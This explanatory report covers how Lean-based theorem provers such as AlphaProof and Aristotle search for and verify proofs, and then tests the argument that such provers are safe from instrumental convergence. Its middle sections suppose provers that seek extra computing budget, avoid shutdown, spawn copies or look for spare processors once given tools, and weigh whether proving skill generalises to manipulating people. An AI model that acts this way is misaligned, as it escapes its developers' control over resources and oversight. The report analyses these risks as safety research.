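# How theorem provers became tool-using agents, and what that does to the case for their safety

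## How a computer searches for a proof and checks it

A theorem prover is a computer program that helps establish mathematical claims. The introduction to Lean's official textbook distinguishes two ways a program can help, by finding a proof or by verifying an existing one. Finding a proof is hard, and the search may never end, but verifying one is routine if it spells out every step in a language with exact rules.

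AI systems now do much of the work of finding proofs. In 2025 and 2026 they also gained the ability to search libraries and papers, run code, and keep working for hours or days. This matters for AI safety because an older argument holds that a theorem prover is an unusually harmless kind of capable AI. According to that argument, a prover only proposes proof steps to a checker, so it has nothing to gain from money, influence or its own survival. Judging the argument requires knowing what the steps and the checker are.

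### Lean, and one small theorem

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and anyone may use and extend it. Most proofs in Lean rely heavily on Mathlib, the main shared library of definitions and proved theorems. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page counts 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions, and a new proof can cite any of them.

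Take a theorem that needs none of them: if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true. Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of an older edition of the textbook, proves it in five instructions. With a name for the theorem, a plainer label for the assumption and one instruction to a line, the proof becomes:

```
theorem and_flip (p : Prop) (q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro both
  cases both with
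  | intro hp hq =>
    constructor
    exact hq
    exact hp
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. `Prop` marks *p* and *q* as propositions, `∧` means "and", and `→` means "if … then". The word `by` means that tactics follow. A tactic is an instruction that changes the proof state, usually by simplifying a goal or splitting it. The proof state is what remains to be proved, together with the facts available at that point. Here is the proof state after each tactic.

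| Tactic | Facts available | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` |
| `intro both` | `both : p ∧ q` | `q ∧ p` |
| `cases both` | `hp : p` and `hq : q` | `q ∧ p` |
| `constructor` | `hp : p` and `hq : q` | `q`, and separately `p` |
| `exact hq` | `hp : p` and `hq : q` | `p` |
| `exact hp` | | nothing |

To prove an "if … then" statement, one assumes the "if" part. The tactic `intro both` does this and names the assumption *both*. `cases both` splits the assumption into its two halves, and `constructor` splits the goal in two, since proving "*q* and *p*" means proving each. The two `exact` lines then supply the fact that matches each goal.

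The tactics build a proof term. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues use the same theorem as an illustration in their 2025 paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, and they write its proof term as `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`. This is a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns the pair in the opposite order. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks whether the term proves the statement, regardless of how the term was produced. A tactic may be clumsy, buggy or the output of a neural network, but according to Lean's reference manual, the worst result is a confusing error message, never a false theorem. This assurance depends on the kernel being correct, and people wrote the kernel, so it can contain errors.

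Checking is also cheap. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* times independent checkers on an export of the whole of Mathlib, 112.1 million lines long, and the fastest finishes in 63 seconds. (The export holds finished proof terms, so the time leaves out the work of running the tactics.)

The kernel's approval does not cover two things that will be important later. One is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Writing `sorry` closes any goal, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. The current edition of Lean's textbook shows this with a deliberately bad step, which replaces the 3 in 2 + 3 = 5 with an arbitrary number *x*. The new goal, 2 + *x* = 5, has no proof, but `sorry` closes it anyway. People use the placeholder to sketch an argument, then replace each `sorry` with a real proof before the work is finished.

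The other is whether the formal statement means what was intended. If someone had typed `p ∧ q → p ∧ q` by mistake, Lean would have certified a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Translating a statement or proof from ordinary mathematical language into Lean is called formalization, and it goes wrong often enough to be a research problem of its own. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, had to correct a widely used benchmark in which some formal statements were false and others had assumptions that contradicted each other.

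### Learning from the verdict

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Much of the difficulty is finding a reward that developers can trust. For a proof in ordinary English, they have to compare the final answer with a known solution or ask another model for its opinion, which may be wrong. Lean can check a proof reliably without either. The company Harmonic, in *Aristotle* (2025), its report on the prover of that name, gives this fast and reliable reward as a main reason for working in Lean.

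*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed AI4Math team, uses the simplest scheme: the model receives 1 if Lean verifies a complete proof and −1 otherwise. AlphaProof instead subtracts 1 for each tactic until the proof is complete or the computing budget runs out, so the shortest proof scores best. Where a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts. The short proof above contains five tactics, but its longest branch has four (`intro`, `cases`, `constructor` and one `exact`), so it scores −4. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule over a plain count of tactics because it favours splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

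### One tactic at a time, or the whole proof at once

Until recently, provers built on language models mostly came in two kinds. A step-level prover sends Lean a single tactic, reads the new proof state, and sends the next. Because any one tactic may be a dead end, the prover tries several at each state and keeps the results as a tree, whose branches are possible continuations of the proof. AlphaProof's neural network supplies two things at every point of this tree: a list of tactics worth trying, and an estimate of how many tactics the proof still needs. At a state *s*, the search follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of

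$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a|s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here *Q* is high when the proof looks nearly finished, π is the probability that the network gives to the tactic, and *N* counts how often the search has already gone that way. The settings *c* and τ adjust the balance. The right-hand term steers the search towards plausible tactics that it has hardly tried, and it shrinks as visits increase. After a split, every part needs a proof. The search starts with the part that looks hardest, since proving the easier parts is of little use if that one can't be proved.

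A whole-proof prover instead writes out a complete proof, often after long reasoning in ordinary language, and submits it to Lean once. Hubert and colleagues credit a system called Baldur with pioneering the approach. Its weakness is that one misremembered theorem name makes the whole proof fail, and the model can't learn of the mistake from Lean until it has finished writing.

*Seed-Prover 1.5*, a paper from ByteDance, argues that step-level provers consult Lean too often and whole-proof provers too seldom. The paper presents a design that sits between the two, so its criticism of both is to be expected. AlphaProof did rather well by consulting Lean constantly. It solved 27.9% of a set of 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, with two minutes of computing per problem on one TPU (a tensor processing unit, Google's chip for AI work). DeepSeek-Prover-V2,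 a strong whole-proof model, solved 5.3% of the same problems at its largest computing budget.

### AlphaProof, a narrow prover

AlphaProof is the clearest example of a system that only proposes proof steps. Its network has 3 billion parameters, which is small compared with current language models. It takes the proof state as text and outputs tactics as text. DeepMind first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 pairs of proof state and tactic from the human proofs in Mathlib.

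After that, AlphaProof needed problems to practise on, and there were far too few in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were unfaithful, but they were still useful for practice because AlphaProof's task was to prove or disprove each statement as written. The network learned only from attempts that ended in a proof or disproof verified by Lean.

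For the hardest problems, the team added a stage it calls test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trains on these as it did on the original 80 million, until it proves the target problem or reaches its computing limit. This takes a great deal of computation per problem, as the team's results show. The olympiad column covers 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students.

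| Computing per problem (average) | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Computing grows 360,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, which doubles the score on the Putnam problems and adds 25 percentage points on the olympiad ones. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* takes its figure of about 500 TPU-days per problem, or fifty chips running for ten days, from the last row. It describes the accompanying 56% as a score on the full Putnam benchmark, but that is the score on the 189 problems DeepMind had held back for testing.

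Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that its systems had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof proved three of them, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of test-time training. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs by the official rules and gave each full points.

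Experts formalized the problems by hand before AlphaProof worked on them, and they were unable to formalize one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. Several problems also asked for an answer before a proof ("find all functions such that…"), and a Lean statement must include that answer. For these the team used a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs and produced 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof then tried to eliminate the wrong ones. Searching for ten minutes per candidate, it disproved 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. The 2024 pipeline therefore included a model with access to Python, but AlphaProof itself had no such access and could change only a proof state.

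Later systems have outperformed AlphaProof. Harmonic's *Aristotle* produced formal solutions to five of the six 2025 olympiad problems, a gold-medal result, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* solved 88% of the full set of 660 Putnam problems. Both combined formal proof search with abilities that AlphaProof lacked.

### Agents, tools and the worry about goals

A prover gets most of those abilities through tool calls. A tool call is a language model's request to run an outside program, such as a search or a Python script, and the result comes back to the model as text. To prove the small theorem above, a model might search the library for "and, in the other order". The search would return `And.symm`, the name under which Lean already has this theorem, and the proof would shrink to one line.

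The model writes tool calls but does not run them. The software around it, called the harness, carries them out, stores the model's notes and controls when it stops. A careful developer runs the programs inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other machines and the internet, so that a bad command cannot do harm outside it. How much a prover can do therefore depends at least as much on its harness and sandbox as on the model.

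In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that acts in an environment and receives rewards, and Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof an agent in this sense. In current usage, and in the rest of this report, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool call, reading the result, and using it to choose the next call, without an order of steps fixed in advance.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals favour the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A system built to prove theorems and one built to book flights would both do better with more computing power, and neither could do its task if switched off. The claim can apply to a system with no malice and a harmless goal, provided the system can act on such aims. Whether a prover can do so depends on five conditions concerning its actions, inputs, reward, budget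 and length of run.

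## The argument that a theorem prover has nothing to gain outside the proof

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the worry that artificial agents may seek power and permanently disempower humanity in the process. The worry rests on instrumental convergence, since power helps with almost any goal. Defenders of theorem provers reply that nothing a prover could acquire would help it prove the theorem. They usually make this argument in a sentence or two and leave its assumptions unstated, so the five conditions below are this report's own reconstruction.

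1. *Closed actions.* Every action the prover can take changes the proof state and nothing else. It can apply a tactic, but it can't send a message or rent a computer.
2. *Mathematical inputs.* During the task the prover sees only mathematics: goals, available facts, library theorems and Lean's error messages. It learns nothing about the machine it runs on or the people who run it.
3. *Sound check.* Reward comes only from a valid proof of the statement that the developers set.
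4. *Fixed budget.* The prover can't enlarge its own time, computing power or memory.
5. *Bounded run.* The run ends at a proof or at the limit, and nothing carries over to the next one.

Suppose a system meets all five conditions. Only a proof earns reward, and only tactics bring a proof closer. Money and influence are useless to the system because it can't turn them into tactics. More computing power would help, but the system can't get any. Staying switched on after the run would earn it no reward. The prover would therefore have no reason to seek the things that instrumental convergence predicts, however single-mindedly it pursued its goal.

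The other conditions still matter when a prover's actions are closed, so that it can only change a proof state. A harness might grant extra time to any run that appears to be making progress, and the prover could then lengthen its run with tactics alone, by splitting off easy goals and closing them. With a flawed checker, the prover could be rewarded for a bad proof without acting outside the proof state. If notes carried over between runs, the prover would have a reason to spend one run preparing for the next. Restricting inputs to mathematics adds a second line of defence. If there is a gap in the limits on its actions, a prover that knows nothing about its surroundings is less likely to find it.

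The condition of closed actions can also fail for a prover that writes only tactics. Lean is a general programming language, and a tactic proof can contain code that reads files or starts other programs. The condition holds only if the software that passes tactics to Lean rejects such code.

### Proof search as a decision process

A Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, makes the argument exact. In this model, a system in some state chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. "Markov" means that the response depends only on the current state and action. The process has a finite horizon if it stops after a set number of steps.

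For a prover, the state *s* is the proof state and the action *a* is a tactic. The new state *T*(*s*, *a*) is whatever Lean returns. It is deterministic, because the same tactic applied to the same proof state gives the same result. A tactic that fails leaves the proof state as it was but still uses up a step. The prover receives a reward of 1 when no goals remain and 0 otherwise, and it has at most *B* steps. Let *V*<sub>*b*</sub>(*s*) be the best reward it can obtain from *s* with *b* steps left. Then

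$$V_b(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ has no open goals}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ has open goals and } b=0\\ \max_a V_{b-1}(T(s,a)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The last line means that the value of a position is the value of the best position one tactic away. Working backwards from the end shows that *V*<sub>*B*</sub> is 1 if some proof takes at most *B* tactics, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prover may use only the five tactics that proved the small theorem about *p* and *q* earlier. The value for that theorem is then 1 with a budget of five steps and 0 with four. If the prover may also use the library theorem `And.symm`, one step is enough.

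AlphaProof searches a tree and can return to earlier proof states. The model covers this if *s* stands for the whole tree explored so far. AlphaProof's actual reward subtracts 1 for each tactic, which changes which proof scores best but not the rest of the model.

Now let *w* stand for everything outside the proof: bank accounts, other computers, the developers and their plans. Under the five conditions, one step does this:

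$$(s,\,w)\;\longrightarrow\;(T(s,a),\;U(w))$$

Here *U* describes how the rest of the world changes. It doesn't depend on *a*, so the prover's choice of tactics has no effect on *w* during the run. Neither *T* nor the reward depends on *w*, so giving the prover a million dollars wouldn't change *V*.

Each condition determines part of the model. Closed actions mean that *a* does not appear in *U*. Mathematical inputs mean that the prover chooses its tactic from *s* alone, without seeing *w*. A sound check makes the reward depend only on whether *s* is a finished proof. The fixed budget makes *B* a constant, and the bounded run means that the sum of rewards ends at the last step.

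The prover's result does reach the outside world. If only the kernel checks the proof, that result is a single bit, valid or not valid. If mathematicians read the proof, they take in text the prover wrote, possibly hundreds of pages of it, so the claim that the prover has no effect on *w* is only approximately true. The approximation is good for a short tactic proof and much worse for a system that explains its work in conversation.

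Instrumental convergence still operates inside the proof. If a left path leads to one ending and a right path leads to two, a random ranking of the three endings puts the best one on the right two times out of three. Most rankings therefore favour going right, because there are more options there. Similarly, a prover does well to keep several routes to its goal open, or to prove lemmas (intermediate results) that many later steps can use, since lemmas are its only resources in this model.

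### What a larger budget would be worth

The fixed budget limits the prover's time and computing power, which are the outside resources it could most obviously use. Suppose each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows this chance, using invented numbers, for an ordinary theorem (*p* = 0.02) and a very hard one (*p* = 0.0001).

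| Chance per attempt | 30 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 45% | 99.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

For the ordinary theorem, raising the budget from 30 attempts to 300 raises the chance of a proof from 45% to near certainty. Any action that enlarged the budget would be worth taking, if one existed, even if it used up many of the attempts. Suppose the prover could use 20 of its 30 attempts to try for a total budget of 300, with a 50% chance of getting it. It would have 280 attempts left if it succeeded and 10 if it failed, and its overall chance of proving the theorem would rise from 45% to 59%. The gamble improves the prover's chance as long as the probability of getting the larger budget is above roughly one in three.

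Being able to avoid shutdown is useful for the same reason. Switching the prover off after ten attempts shrinks its budget, which lowers its chance of finding a proof from 45% to 18%. The prover is therefore better off running, even if it has no fear of death.

Once the prover has 300 attempts at the ordinary theorem, a further 2,700 add almost nothing, so a goal that it can finish gives it only a limited incentive to seek more computing power. The incentive lasts much longer for the hard theorem. An open problem that nobody knows how to solve is the kind of task where extra resources stay useful.

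Extra attempts help real provers less than this arithmetic implies, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. AlphaProof's scores did rise with its computing budget, but far more slowly than the budget itself.

In the model, none of this has any effect, because no tactic enlarges *B*. It starts to matter when a harness lets a prover start copies of itself or decide how long to keep going. A developer can have legitimate reasons to offer such an action, and presumably wants the prover to use it on a hard theorem. But the reward is the same whether the extra computing power comes from the permitted action or from some other route, so training on that reward alone gives the system no reason to prefer the permitted one.

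### Whether such a prover could do anything important

In September 2021 the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this kind of system in a written debate organised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out very little. He was interested in what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. If an AI that only proved theorems, and didn't need to explain them to people, could perform one, he would want to drop everything else and pursue it. He added that he wouldn't know how to build even that AI safely.

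Yudkowsky also asked readers not to report any of his replies as his "main" argument, because what he says in a debate depends on what the other person doubts. This section therefore presents them as individual replies.

A reader of the debates later applied the remark about theorem provers to inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on. The reader suggested that this might fundamentally be a mathematical problem. One would write down a precise property, for instance that an optimizer (a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal) never creates another optimizer that defeats its purpose. A theorem prover would then show that an optimizer with this property exists, and the proof would contain a recipe for it. The reader thought this would be safe because the prover needn't know anything about people or the universe, and solving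 a maths problem "doesn't steer the universe into any particular place at all".

That sentence summarizes the argument from closed actions and mathematical inputs. The reader then asked where the argument went wrong, and suggested that people might be unable to state the theorem, that a proof might not help much, or that the search for the proof might itself be dangerous.

In the shorter of two answers, the respondent picked the first option, with "a light side order" of danger in the search that didn't matter because of the first. The respondent asked how anyone would state a theorem that an AI, inventing whatever technology the job takes, will put two strawberries that are identical down to the cells on a plate without destroying the world, and said that whoever could state it would have done "250%" of the work of making the AI safe. The respondent was very likely Yudkowsky, since a commenter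 in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022) connects the strawberry example with him.

A second respondent explained why stating the theorem is the hard part. An agent can be treated as a function that takes a description of how actions lead to outcomes and returns an action. One could ask for a proof that some such function always returns the best action. That function exists and is called argmax, but knowing this doesn't help, because argmax just means checking every action and taking the best. One could instead ask for a function that finds a fairly good action with limited computing. But someone would still have to supply the description, which requires a usable model of the world, predictions of what each action would lead to, and judgments of how good each result would be. Anyone who can do all this has solved most of the problem and could probably build the safe system directly, without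 a prover. The respondent allowed that some simpler theorem might matter, but knew of nobody with a convincing candidate.

A similar dispute arose over *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a catalogue of uses for an imaginary device that proves any provable statement. A critic objected that a prover needs a formal statement to work from, and that most of the listed uses assumed one already existed. The list's compiler answered that it was only meant to refute the claim that provers "would not help at all", and estimated that two or three of the items were practical.

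These objections are largely about how useful a closed prover would be, not how safe, and most of them don't undermine the reader's claim that proving a theorem doesn't steer the universe anywhere. The exception is the "light side order", which the short answer doesn't explain. The reader had guessed that a prover asked about the properties of dangerous optimizers may have to reason about them in such detail that it ends up running something close to one, a couple of commands away from being let loose. If so, restricting a prover to mathematical inputs gives less protection than it seems to, because a description of a dangerous agent is also mathematics. The worry has little force for olympiad problems, and nobody in the exchange gave an example of it happening.

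If a prover is only as useful as the statements people can give it, its developers will want it to help produce those statements by reading papers, trying examples and writing the formalization. Each of these tasks takes it further from the kind of prover the argument assumes.

### Whether the skills stay inside mathematics

Ngo's own proposal in the debate was to train an AI to prove whatever theorems it receives, perhaps against another AI that sets them. He expected that it could become far better than any human at this without having goals about the real world.

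Yudkowsky replied that this looks plausible only to someone who doesn't know what proving theorems requires. He argued that humans prove theorems with the same reasoning their ancestors used to make stone tools and deal with one another. If we understood that reasoning, he claimed, we would find it more plausible that an AI's skill at proving theorems would "generalize to chipping handaxes and manipulating humans". He compared this to training a system to drive red cars very well, which would also make it able to drive blue ones because the two tasks have so much in common.

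Yudkowsky sees a deeper pattern common to proving theorems and manipulating people, but he said that he had never had much luck explaining it, so the claim rests mainly on the human example. A commenter on the transcript pointed out that evolution never selected humans for proving theorems, so any human who proves them must be reusing abilities that evolved for something else. We would see this whether or not it is possible to be good at mathematics and nothing else. The commenter still counted the human case as some evidence, since it shows that at least one kind of mind that proves theorems also reasons about people, though it can't show that every such mind does.

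The same commenter also objected to Yudkowsky's remark that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world". The remark is true of a program that plays the arcade game Pac-Man, yet the best possible way of playing Pac-Man harms nobody. The danger depends on whether the best solutions to the system's problem involve people. A proof state is like Pac-Man in this respect, because the best solutions consist of good tactics. The comparison holds as long as the system is confined to the proof, and I read the five conditions as a description of that confinement.

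In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a document from later the same month, Ngo took his evidence from the history of AI. Programs had mastered chess, Go and protein folding while remaining far less general than people had expected they would need to be. The chess program that beat the best humans was useless for practically everything else. Yudkowsky accepted something similar for a single theorem, the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. He thought a "shallow" system might prove it by memorizing many patterns and searching deeply, without understanding mathematics as humans do. But Ngo was thinking of a mind that understands mathematics better than humans do, and perhaps understands little else. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about a system of modest intelligence trained only on subjects like mathematics, and more worried about one at Einstein's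 level.

AlphaProof came three years later and, with its vast practice and long searches, resembles the shallow system Yudkowsky described. It is evidence that olympiad mathematics, at least, doesn't require a mind that can also manipulate people. It is weaker evidence about research mathematics, which its olympiad and Putnam scores don't measure.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had set a different threshold. In a preface to a chat between Yudkowsky and anonymous guests, also from September 2021, he wrote that "good" theorem proving is "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities. Soares was explaining why he expected AGI within decades, not discussing the safety of provers. He didn't define "good", which makes the remark hard to test. AlphaProof is a counterexample if a silver medal at the olympiad counts as good,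 but not if only original research does.

Yudkowsky and Ngo's dispute over whether general abilities would grow out of mathematical ones matters less for many newer provers, which start as general language models. They learned to write letters, programs and persuasive essays from human text before anyone trained them on Lean, so explaining why they could write to a person doesn't require a theory of deep patterns. During a proof, the software around them keeps them from writing to anyone.

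### What a prover can do and what it tends to do

Yudkowsky's car example separates ability from disposition, a distinction that tends to get lost in the argument about provers. An ability is something a system would succeed at if it tried, given its skills and the actions available to it, while a disposition is what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. Yudkowsky thought it impossible to build a superb driver of red cars that can't drive blue ones, but he allowed that one might try to build a system that can drive blue cars and refuses to.

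Ngo's claim that a prover could lack real-world goals concerns what the system is disposed to do. Yudkowsky's reply about handaxes is mostly about what it is able to do. The two claims are compatible, because a system might have the ability to manipulate people without any tendency to do it.

The decision process determines what a prover is able to do. Under the five conditions, no sequence of tactics affects anything outside the proof, whatever goes on inside the network. A prover that wanted to take over the world would be as harmless as one that didn't, at least until someone read its output. This is a great strength of the argument, because researchers can check a list of permitted actions far more easily than what a neural network is inclined to do.

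A closed prover has no chance to behave badly, so even a million well-behaved runs are almost no evidence about its disposition. Two networks could choose exactly the same tactic in every proof state and still behave differently once connected to a harness that also accepts commands to other computers. One might go on writing tactics while the other starts looking for spare processors. Training inside the closed process could not have distinguished them, because they behaved identically there and earned identical rewards.

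There is still reason to expect the network to be harmless. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay written largely as a story, an imagined developer reassures himself that his language model has no wants. He reasons that training never rewarded it for gathering resources to become a better thinker, so it had no occasion to learn to do so. This argument is quite persuasive for a prover trained only on proof states, because looking for spare processors is a complicated skill that a network is unlikely to acquire by accident.

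The argument is weaker for provers built from general language models, whose training text includes many accounts of people acquiring money and computers. If developers then train such a model by reinforcement learning in a setting where a longer run or an extra machine leads to more proofs, the training rewards gathering resources, within whatever limits the setting enforces. Ngo himself said that he would be "significantly less optimistic" if AI systems had needed training in complex environments before they could reason. Language models didn't need such training first, but provers that learn to use tools get some of it afterwards.

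Adding a tool to a prover immediately changes what it can do and may not change its disposition. The prover might never misuse the tool, but the list of permitted actions is no longer enough to show that. Anyone who claims that it won't misuse the tool has to find out how it behaves when it has the tool, a hard theorem, and too little time.

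## Aristotle at the 2025 olympiad: proof search combined with informal reasoning

Harmonic's Aristotle, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is built around a proof search much like AlphaProof's. A language model reasons in ordinary English, drafts proofs and breaks them into lemmas. Geometry problems go to a separate program, and another model, which can run code, works out the answers to problems that ask for one. The search alone comes close to meeting the five conditions. Whether the whole system meets them is less clear, and depends partly on engineering details that have little to do with mathematics.

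### Searching a graph of proof states

The search starts from a piece of Lean code with at least one `sorry` in it and tries to replace every `sorry` with a proof. It builds up a map of proof states in rounds:

1. Starting from the original goal, the program follows the step that currently looks best at each state, until it reaches a state that it has hardly explored.
2. The model writes some candidate next steps for that state, and Lean runs them to produce new states.
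3. The model estimates how promising each new state is.
4. The program passes the estimates back along the path, so that the next round chooses with better information.

A step, or action, is a string of Lean code. It may contain one or more tactics and comments in English, so the model writes freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. Before each step, the model receives the proof state, the steps that led there and, if one exists, a proof in ordinary English. Lean doesn't need the history, but the developers found that the model got stuck in loops less often when it could see it.

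Before each step, the model also produces hidden reasoning that isn't passed to later steps. The comments in its code are passed on, so they work as notes. The developers forced the model to write comments early in training, and it kept writing them later, when only the reward encouraged it. *Aristotle* concludes that the comments help the search, which seems fair, although the paper gives no scores for a version without them.

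Aristotle chooses between steps with a rule from the same family as AlphaProof's formula, which adds an exploration bonus to an estimate of success. To measure how plausible each step is, it samples several steps and uses each one's share of the sample, counting steps that lead to the same result as one. The probability that the model gives to a step's text would understate the plausibility of many steps, because they can be written in several ways. In the small theorem about *p* and *q*, `exact ⟨hq, hp⟩` and `exact And.intro hq hp` both finish the proof after `cases both`, and each would get only part of the probability.

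Harmonic doesn't give its exact formula, but AlphaProof's shows how such a rule behaves. The example below uses invented numbers, with the settings *c* and τ both equal to 1.

| Step | Share of 8 samples | Visits so far | Estimated success | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| B | 2/8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| C | 1/8 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The search tries B next, even though the model proposed A more often. If B's estimate is 0.40 after two more visits, its score falls to 0.57 while A's rises to 0.60, so the search tries A next.

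Here too, a step that leaves several goals open works only if every one of them has a proof. Let *V*(*s*) be 1 if the state *s* has a proof and 0 if not, and let *S*(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that remain after step *a*. Then

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{s'\in S(s,a)}V(s')$$

A step that leaves no goals has finished that part of the proof, so the minimum over an empty set counts as 1. The formula is the same as for a game in which one player chooses a step and an opponent replies with the hardest goal to prove. The search has only estimates of *V*, each with a margin of error. It picks the step with the highest upper limit, then, like AlphaProof, works on the remaining goal that looks hardest, which is the one with the lowest lower limit.

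Some goals are false, so no search can prove them. At every state with a single goal, Aristotle therefore has an extra move that replaces the goal with its negation. If the search proves the negation, Aristotle can abandon that state and every step that depends on it.

Disproofs also help people find errors in formal statements. Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of a Lean textbook on analysis by the mathematician Terence Tao, and it found four exercises that were false as written. One was to prove that a function has derivative *L* at a point *x*₀ exactly when, close to *x*₀, the gap between the function and the line of slope *L* through its graph at *x*₀ is strictly smaller than any chosen fraction of the distance to *x*₀. At *x*₀ itself, the gap and the distance are both zero, so the condition requires 0 < 0. Aristotle gave the constant function 0 as a counterexample.

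Harmonic calls the method a graph search because different routes can lead to the same proof state. For example, rewriting the left side of an equation and then the right gives the same result as the reverse order. If two states have the same goals, facts and variable names, Aristotle treats them as one, so any information about that state helps every route through it.

The model learns from the searches it guides. Harmonic starts with a general pretrained language model and trains it to write the steps that appeared in successful proofs. The model also learns which states are promising by training on states that the search proved and on nearby states that the search disproved or failed to prove after a lot of work. The improved model then guides the next searches.

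### The lemma loop

The search can solve many hard problems alone, but it does better with a plan. Aristotle makes a plan for each theorem in four stages before the search begins. In each stage, it queries a language model several times, and the model can reconsider its first output.

1. The model writes an informal proof.
2. It reorganises the proof as a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof and each building on earlier ones.
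3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean checks the translations, and the model corrects the ones that produce errors.

The search then attempts the lemmas, followed by the theorem, and it can use any lemma it has already proved.

Mistakes survive all four stages. Informal proofs have gaps, and a lemma can pass Lean's check for errors yet mistranslate the informal statement. These mistakes waste time but don't threaten the result, because the final theorem still needs a complete proof. The search can't prove a mistranslated lemma that is false, and proving a true one only adds an unneeded fact.

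An informal proof can be useful even when it is wrong. The fourth olympiad problem concerned an infinite sequence of positive integers, and Aristotle's draft included an argument that once the sequence took a step down, it became strictly decreasing and must eventually become constant. A strictly decreasing sequence can't become constant, and one step down doesn't imply another. Harmonic's team traces the confusion to the word "decreasing", which has three different meanings in the draft. Lean doesn't allow such ambiguity, and Aristotle repaired the argument during formalization while keeping its main idea.

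If the theorem is still unproved at the end, the model receives its list of lemmas, each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved ones and adds new ones. It is instructed to consider whether the strategy is unworkable, or sound but with steps that are too large for the search. The new lemmas go through translation and correction as before, and the cycle can repeat many times.

This outer loop requires much broader abilities than the search does. Planning, noticing why a plan failed and writing a better one are skills that apply well beyond Lean. In Aristotle, though, the model has few ways to use these skills, because the loop's output is a file of lemmas for the search to attempt.

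### Retraining during the problem

Aristotle also learns from the problem it is working on. In test-time training, it attempts the main problem and the lemmas from the outer loop several times. If the main problem remains unsolved, the system retrains its model on records of those attempts and tries again. AlphaProof instead trained on variants of the problem that Gemini had written. Aristotle's lemmas serve a similar purpose, since they are smaller problems related to the target.

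Before the olympiad, Harmonic found that this method solved difficult problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same amount of search, but it gives no numbers. The method seems most likely to help with unfamiliar definitions, for which Mathlib has few theorems and the model has to string together long chains of basic commands. Once the model has trained on the chains that worked, it can produce them more easily. Work on lemmas from one plan can also help with lemmas from another, because the model trains on all the attempts.

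### Five problems, and what they took

Harmonic's staff translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Aristotle proved four of them in Lean and solved the geometry problem with a separate program called Yuclid. Neither Aristotle nor the gold-level systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved the sixth problem, about placing tiles on a 2025 by 2025 grid.

Yuclid, which was designed mainly for speed, first uses a numerical diagram to find the geometric rules that could apply. It then repeatedly applies those rules to the facts it has established, and solves equations that relate lengths and angles. On a standard set of 30 olympiad geometry problems, with the diagrams prepared in advance, it solved 17 and ran out of new deductions on the rest, taking about 0.4 seconds in total on one processor core.

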